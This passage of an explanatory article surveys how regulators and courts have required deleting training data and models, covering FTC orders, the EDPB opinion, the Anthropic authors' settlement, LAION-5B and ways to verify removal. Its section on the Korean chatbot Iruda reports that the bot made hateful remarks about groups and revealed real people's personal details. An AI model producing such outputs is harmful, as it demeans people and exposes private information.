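| Face embeddings (lists of numbers that describe a face) made without the user's express consent | 90 days |
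| Any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information | 90 days |

Under the last of these terms, Everalbum had to delete any model built using even one user's face. This applied regardless of what the model's weights still contained, so even successful approximate unlearning would not have exempted it. Everalbum could still train a new model on photos from people who had expressly agreed.

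Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the requirement an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication. Google had paid $170 million over children's data and Facebook $5 billion over its privacy controls, but both had kept the algorithms they developed with the data.

Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury and file a compliance report after a year. The order runs for 20 years and lets the FTC demand further records and interview staff. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reports that the company, which had renamed itself Paravision, said it had already deleted the data and algorithms by the time the FTC finalised the settlement. According to the law firm Mintz, the company's compliance report of January 2022 confirmed this. Mintz takes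 the report as proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms, though it proves only that the company swore it had destroyed them.

The public can read Paravision's compliance report only because a campaign group asked the FTC to publish it. World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* describes years of asking the FTC to publish such reports without requiring freedom-of-information requests. The version that Paravision filed and the FTC published is partly redacted.

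The next order, in 2022, concerned WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The FTC said they had collected children's data without parental permission. The companies had to pay $1.5 million, delete the data they had illegally collected from children under 13, and destroy any algorithms derived from it. They could keep existing records only if parents gave verifiable consent within 30 days, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

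This order probably destroyed nothing besides records. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the FTC never alleged that Kurbo had trained algorithms on the data. It suggests that model deletion might become a standard penalty even in cases where models are not the main issue.

In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used algorithm disgorgement, the forced deletion of models built from improperly obtained data, against two companies. They were Edmodo, an education technology company, and Ring, Amazon's security camera business. Disgorgement is the legal term for making a wrongdoer give up ill-gotten gains. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement* says the Ring order covered algorithms made from videos that the company had unlawfully reviewed. That December the FTC settled with Rite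 Aid, a pharmacy chain, over its use of face recognition on shoppers. Rite Aid had to delete the photos and videos and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom" (order quoted in Mintz, 2024).

If a company labels new photos with a model covered by the order and trains a second model on those labels, the second model appears to be covered too, because that list includes "data" and the labels are derived from the original photos. Everalbum's narrower definition leaves this less clear. Acuris' *FTC's Rite Aid Order* describes the Rite Aid settlement as the first to extend algorithm deletion to third parties.

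### OkCupid's photos and Clarifai's models

The FTC has since become more reluctant to require deletion. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people view deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, note that the agency had required no deletion in a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy. It also required none in its settlement with the dating site OkCupid, published the day Meador spoke.

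The OkCupid case was well suited to the earlier remedy. In 2014 the site gave nearly three million users' photos, with location and demographic data, to Clarifai, a face recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. OkCupid did not tell its users, and its privacy policy ruled out such a transfer. The FTC began investigating after a newspaper report in 2019. The settlement forbids OkCupid and its parent company to misrepresent their data practices but imposes no fine, because the FTC has no power to fine companies for a first offence of this type.

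Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, deleted the material anyway. It certified to the agency on 7 April that the photos were gone. Nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who had criticised the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on them, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026).

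Twelve years passed between the transfer and the deletion. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) points out that Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, and that nobody outside the company knows whether licensed copies or models derived from them still exist elsewhere.

### When a model counts as personal data in Europe

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to erase their personal data, subject to certain conditions. How this applies to a database is clear enough, but how it applies to a trained model depends on whether the model's weights contain personal data.

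Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, whether models trained on personal data contain personal data themselves. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answered that this varies from model to model. Some models obviously contain personal data, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it. Others may have "absorbed" personal data into their parameters although nobody designed them to reveal it.

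A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that somebody could extract the person's data from the model itself or that a query could return it, whether or not the user was looking for it. Regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including the cost, the time and the available technology. A model that anyone can download may therefore need to withstand more attacks than one that only a company's employees can use. The EDPB says the developer has to support a claim of anonymity with evidence.

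If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can fine the developer, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the part of the dataset it had no right to use. If partial erasure isn't possible, the regulator may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. Any order must be proportionate. The factors the EDPB lists for regulators to weigh include the risk to the people concerned, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, and technical and financial feasibility. Regulators may also consider whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining.

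The FTC required Everalbum to delete its model because of how the company had made it. Under the EDPB's opinion, by contrast, a developer that trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous can keep using it, because the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, although regulators can still act against the earlier breach. Removing data from existing weights could therefore allow a developer to keep a model in Europe, even though it would not have allowed Everalbum to keep its own. But the developer would have to show that the information is gone and not just hidden.

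The EDPB also expects a company that uses somebody else's model to check where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has already found that the developer broke the law.

### Does one person's request require a retrain?

The EDPB's list of powers concerns unlawful training. In most erasure requests, though, one person wants their data deleted and the company believes it trained its model lawfully. Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, discusses this situation in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, written for the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Kota argues that the company should delete the person's data wherever it is stored and keep it out of all future training, fine-tuning and feedback loops, but leave existing models unchanged.

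The argument applies only if the training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and tests have already shown that the model does not memorise or leak data. In that case, Kota says, the person's influence is spread so thinly over billions of weights that retraining would hardly improve their privacy. If any condition fails, retraining becomes an option again. Kota adds that a company can guarantee and audit the exclusion of a record from future training, whereas unlearning is not yet reliable enough to base legal compliance on. Kota acknowledges that no regulator has tested this position in an enforcement case.

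Most of the case against relying on dilution comes from the EDPB's opinion, which requires the risk of extraction to be insignificant for any person in the data. The dilution argument applies only to the typical person. Models tend to memorise outliers, so data about someone with a rare name or an unusual life story may be much easier to extract than the average user's, and that person may also have more reason to ask for erasure.

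General tests for leaks can miss the few people whose data a model leaks. Suppose a model reveals private details, such as an address, about one person in 10,000, and the company tests it on 1,000 people chosen at random. There is about a 90 per cent chance (0.9999^1000) that the test finds nothing, even though the model still contains those details.

Excluding the data from future training also has no effect until a new model replaces the old one. If the company has published the old model's weights, some copies may never be replaced.

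Even so, the two positions are similar, because both depend on whether the model can reveal the person's data. Retraining a large model for each request would be extremely expensive, and Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI model disgorgement*, a survey of removal methods, that a retrained model can behave so differently from the old one that it disrupts other systems built around it. Velli (2024), a legal scholar commenting on the EDPB's opinion, notes that erasure may be technically complex for AI models.

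Kota's policy seems defensible if the company tests the model for the particular person who asked, not only in general. The EDPB suggests a similar optional safeguard, in which people could report that a model has repeated their data and explain how they got it to do so. The developer could then reproduce the problem and look for an unlearning method that fixes it.

### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

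The largest recent deletion of training material under a court settlement did not change any model. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for downloading their books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025 the court ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that downloading and keeping pirated ones was not (Hogan Lovells, *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*).

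The settlement follows that line. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works. It also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded and any copies made from them, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by one of the plaintiffs' law firms. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) gives the deadline as 30 days after the final judgment or after the end of any duty to preserve the files as evidence.

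One objector wanted the AI models deleted too. On 20 July, the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this and other requests in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) because they went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. The decision concerns only that settlement and doesn't settle whether a court could order a model's destruction after a trial.

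The order also cites Anthropic's statement that no part of either pirate library was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. If so, destroying those models would not have removed any of the pirated text. The statement does not cover models that Anthropic never released commercially, and the settlement has no terms on what should happen to them. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) stresses that the agreement does not limit authors' right to sue over what the models write or over anything Anthropic did after 25 August 2025.

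### LAION-5B and the models trained on it

Publishers sometimes withdraw a dataset after others have trained models on it. LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022, was a list of more than five billion links to pictures on the web, each with a caption. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained more than 3,000 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION took the dataset offline at once.

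In August 2024, LAION published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of its LAION-5B dataset. It had compared the dataset's links with records of known abuse images from child protection organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, and removed 2,236 links, about one in 2.5 million. Many of those links were probably dead already, so the number of images a developer could have downloaded was smaller.

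The best known model trained on the original dataset was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator whose weights anyone could download. Thiel's report recommended that distributors withdraw models based on it unless someone had added safeguards, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, for another eight months. Runway, which had published it there, took it down in the same week that LAION released the cleaned dataset, and described the removal as the planned retirement of old research models. By then other people had copied the weights and built many models from them, and a copy soon reappeared on Hugging Face.

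Retraining on the cleaned set of links would not have fully solved the problem either. Thiel thought the abuse images probably had some influence on the model, but pointed out that an image generator can also combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex from legal pictures of adults. Preventing that would require removing one of the two subjects from the training data, a much larger purge than 2,236 links.

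### Iruda, a chatbot rebuilt after its data was deleted

The South Korean company Scatter Lab had full control of its model, so it could go further. In December 2020 it launched Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Within three weeks, more than 750,000 people had talked to it. Iruda made hateful remarks about groups including lesbians and disabled people, and sometimes appeared to reveal real people's personal details. Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021.

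South Korea's privacy regulator found that the company behind the chatbot Iruda had trained it on about 9.4 billion private messages from some 600,000 people, who had uploaded their chats to the company's other apps, for example to have a relationship analysed. The regulator fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $93,000. The first version of Iruda used a neural network to pick each reply from about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, so some of its replies were sentences real people had written.

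Scatter Lab announced that it would destroy both the store of replies and the neural network that chose among them. Deleting the store was enough to stop the chatbot from repeating those messages, and deleting the network also removed whatever it had learned from the private chats.

Iruda 2.0 came out in October 2022, after public tests. It used a new model that wrote its own sentences, and Scatter Lab said it had replaced identifying details in the conversations used for training. The company also added a system to detect abusive messages and restrict users who kept sending them. The new version caused no comparable scandal in the months after its launch.

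The case cannot show how much deleting everything and starting again contributed to the new Iruda's apparent success, because Scatter Lab changed the data, the type of model and the safeguards at the same time. Blocking provocative messages alone would have improved the old Iruda's behavior.

### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can confirm that entries have been removed from a public dataset. A researcher with an old copy of LAION-5B can compare it with the new one, and a child protection organisation can check the new list against its own records. Deletion of private files is harder to verify, because inspecting one server can't establish that no copy exists anywhere else. Authors in the Anthropic settlement have to rely on the company's word and on the court, which kept the power to enforce the agreement.

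Someone who can only query a model can tell that a removal has failed if the model reproduces a deleted document at length and the text isn't available elsewhere. If the model doesn't reproduce the document, the information may still be in the weights, as the relearning experiments showed, so queries alone can't confirm that the removal worked.

It is also difficult for outsiders to prove that a model was trained on their data. If a model predicts the text of an author's essay unusually well, the essay may have been in its training data, or the model may simply be good at predicting that kind of prose. To tell which, the author would need to compare its responses with those of a model trained without the essay, and only the developer could train one. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, a 2024 paper that the EDPB cites, makes this argument.

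An author who plans ahead can later test whether a model was trained on an essay. Before publishing, the author draws one of 1,000 meaningless phrases at random, hides it in the essay, and keeps the other 999 secret. A model that was not trained on the essay has only a one in 1,000 chance of assigning the published phrase the highest probability of the thousand. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. It is much better at showing that an essay was used than that it was removed, because a model can lose one odd phrase and still retain the essay's argument.

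An auditor inside the company can examine the process as well as the result. If the developer retrained from scratch, or trained separate parts on separate data and deleted one part, the procedure itself guarantees removal, so the auditor can check the data lists and training logs, or even repeat the run. Approximate unlearning gives the auditor less evidence. Achille, Kearns and colleagues explain that for complex models somebody has to measure how much information is left, and that a good measure is hard to choose. Comparing the treated weights with those of a retrained model reveals little about what a user could extract.

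The logs also have to be complete. A company could show an auditor a faultless retraining run while still using the old model, or a new model trained on its answers, in another product. The FTC's order against Everalbum dealt with this by making false statements a crime and giving the agency the right to question employees. Neither measure helps once the weights have been released outside the company, as Stable Diffusion's were.
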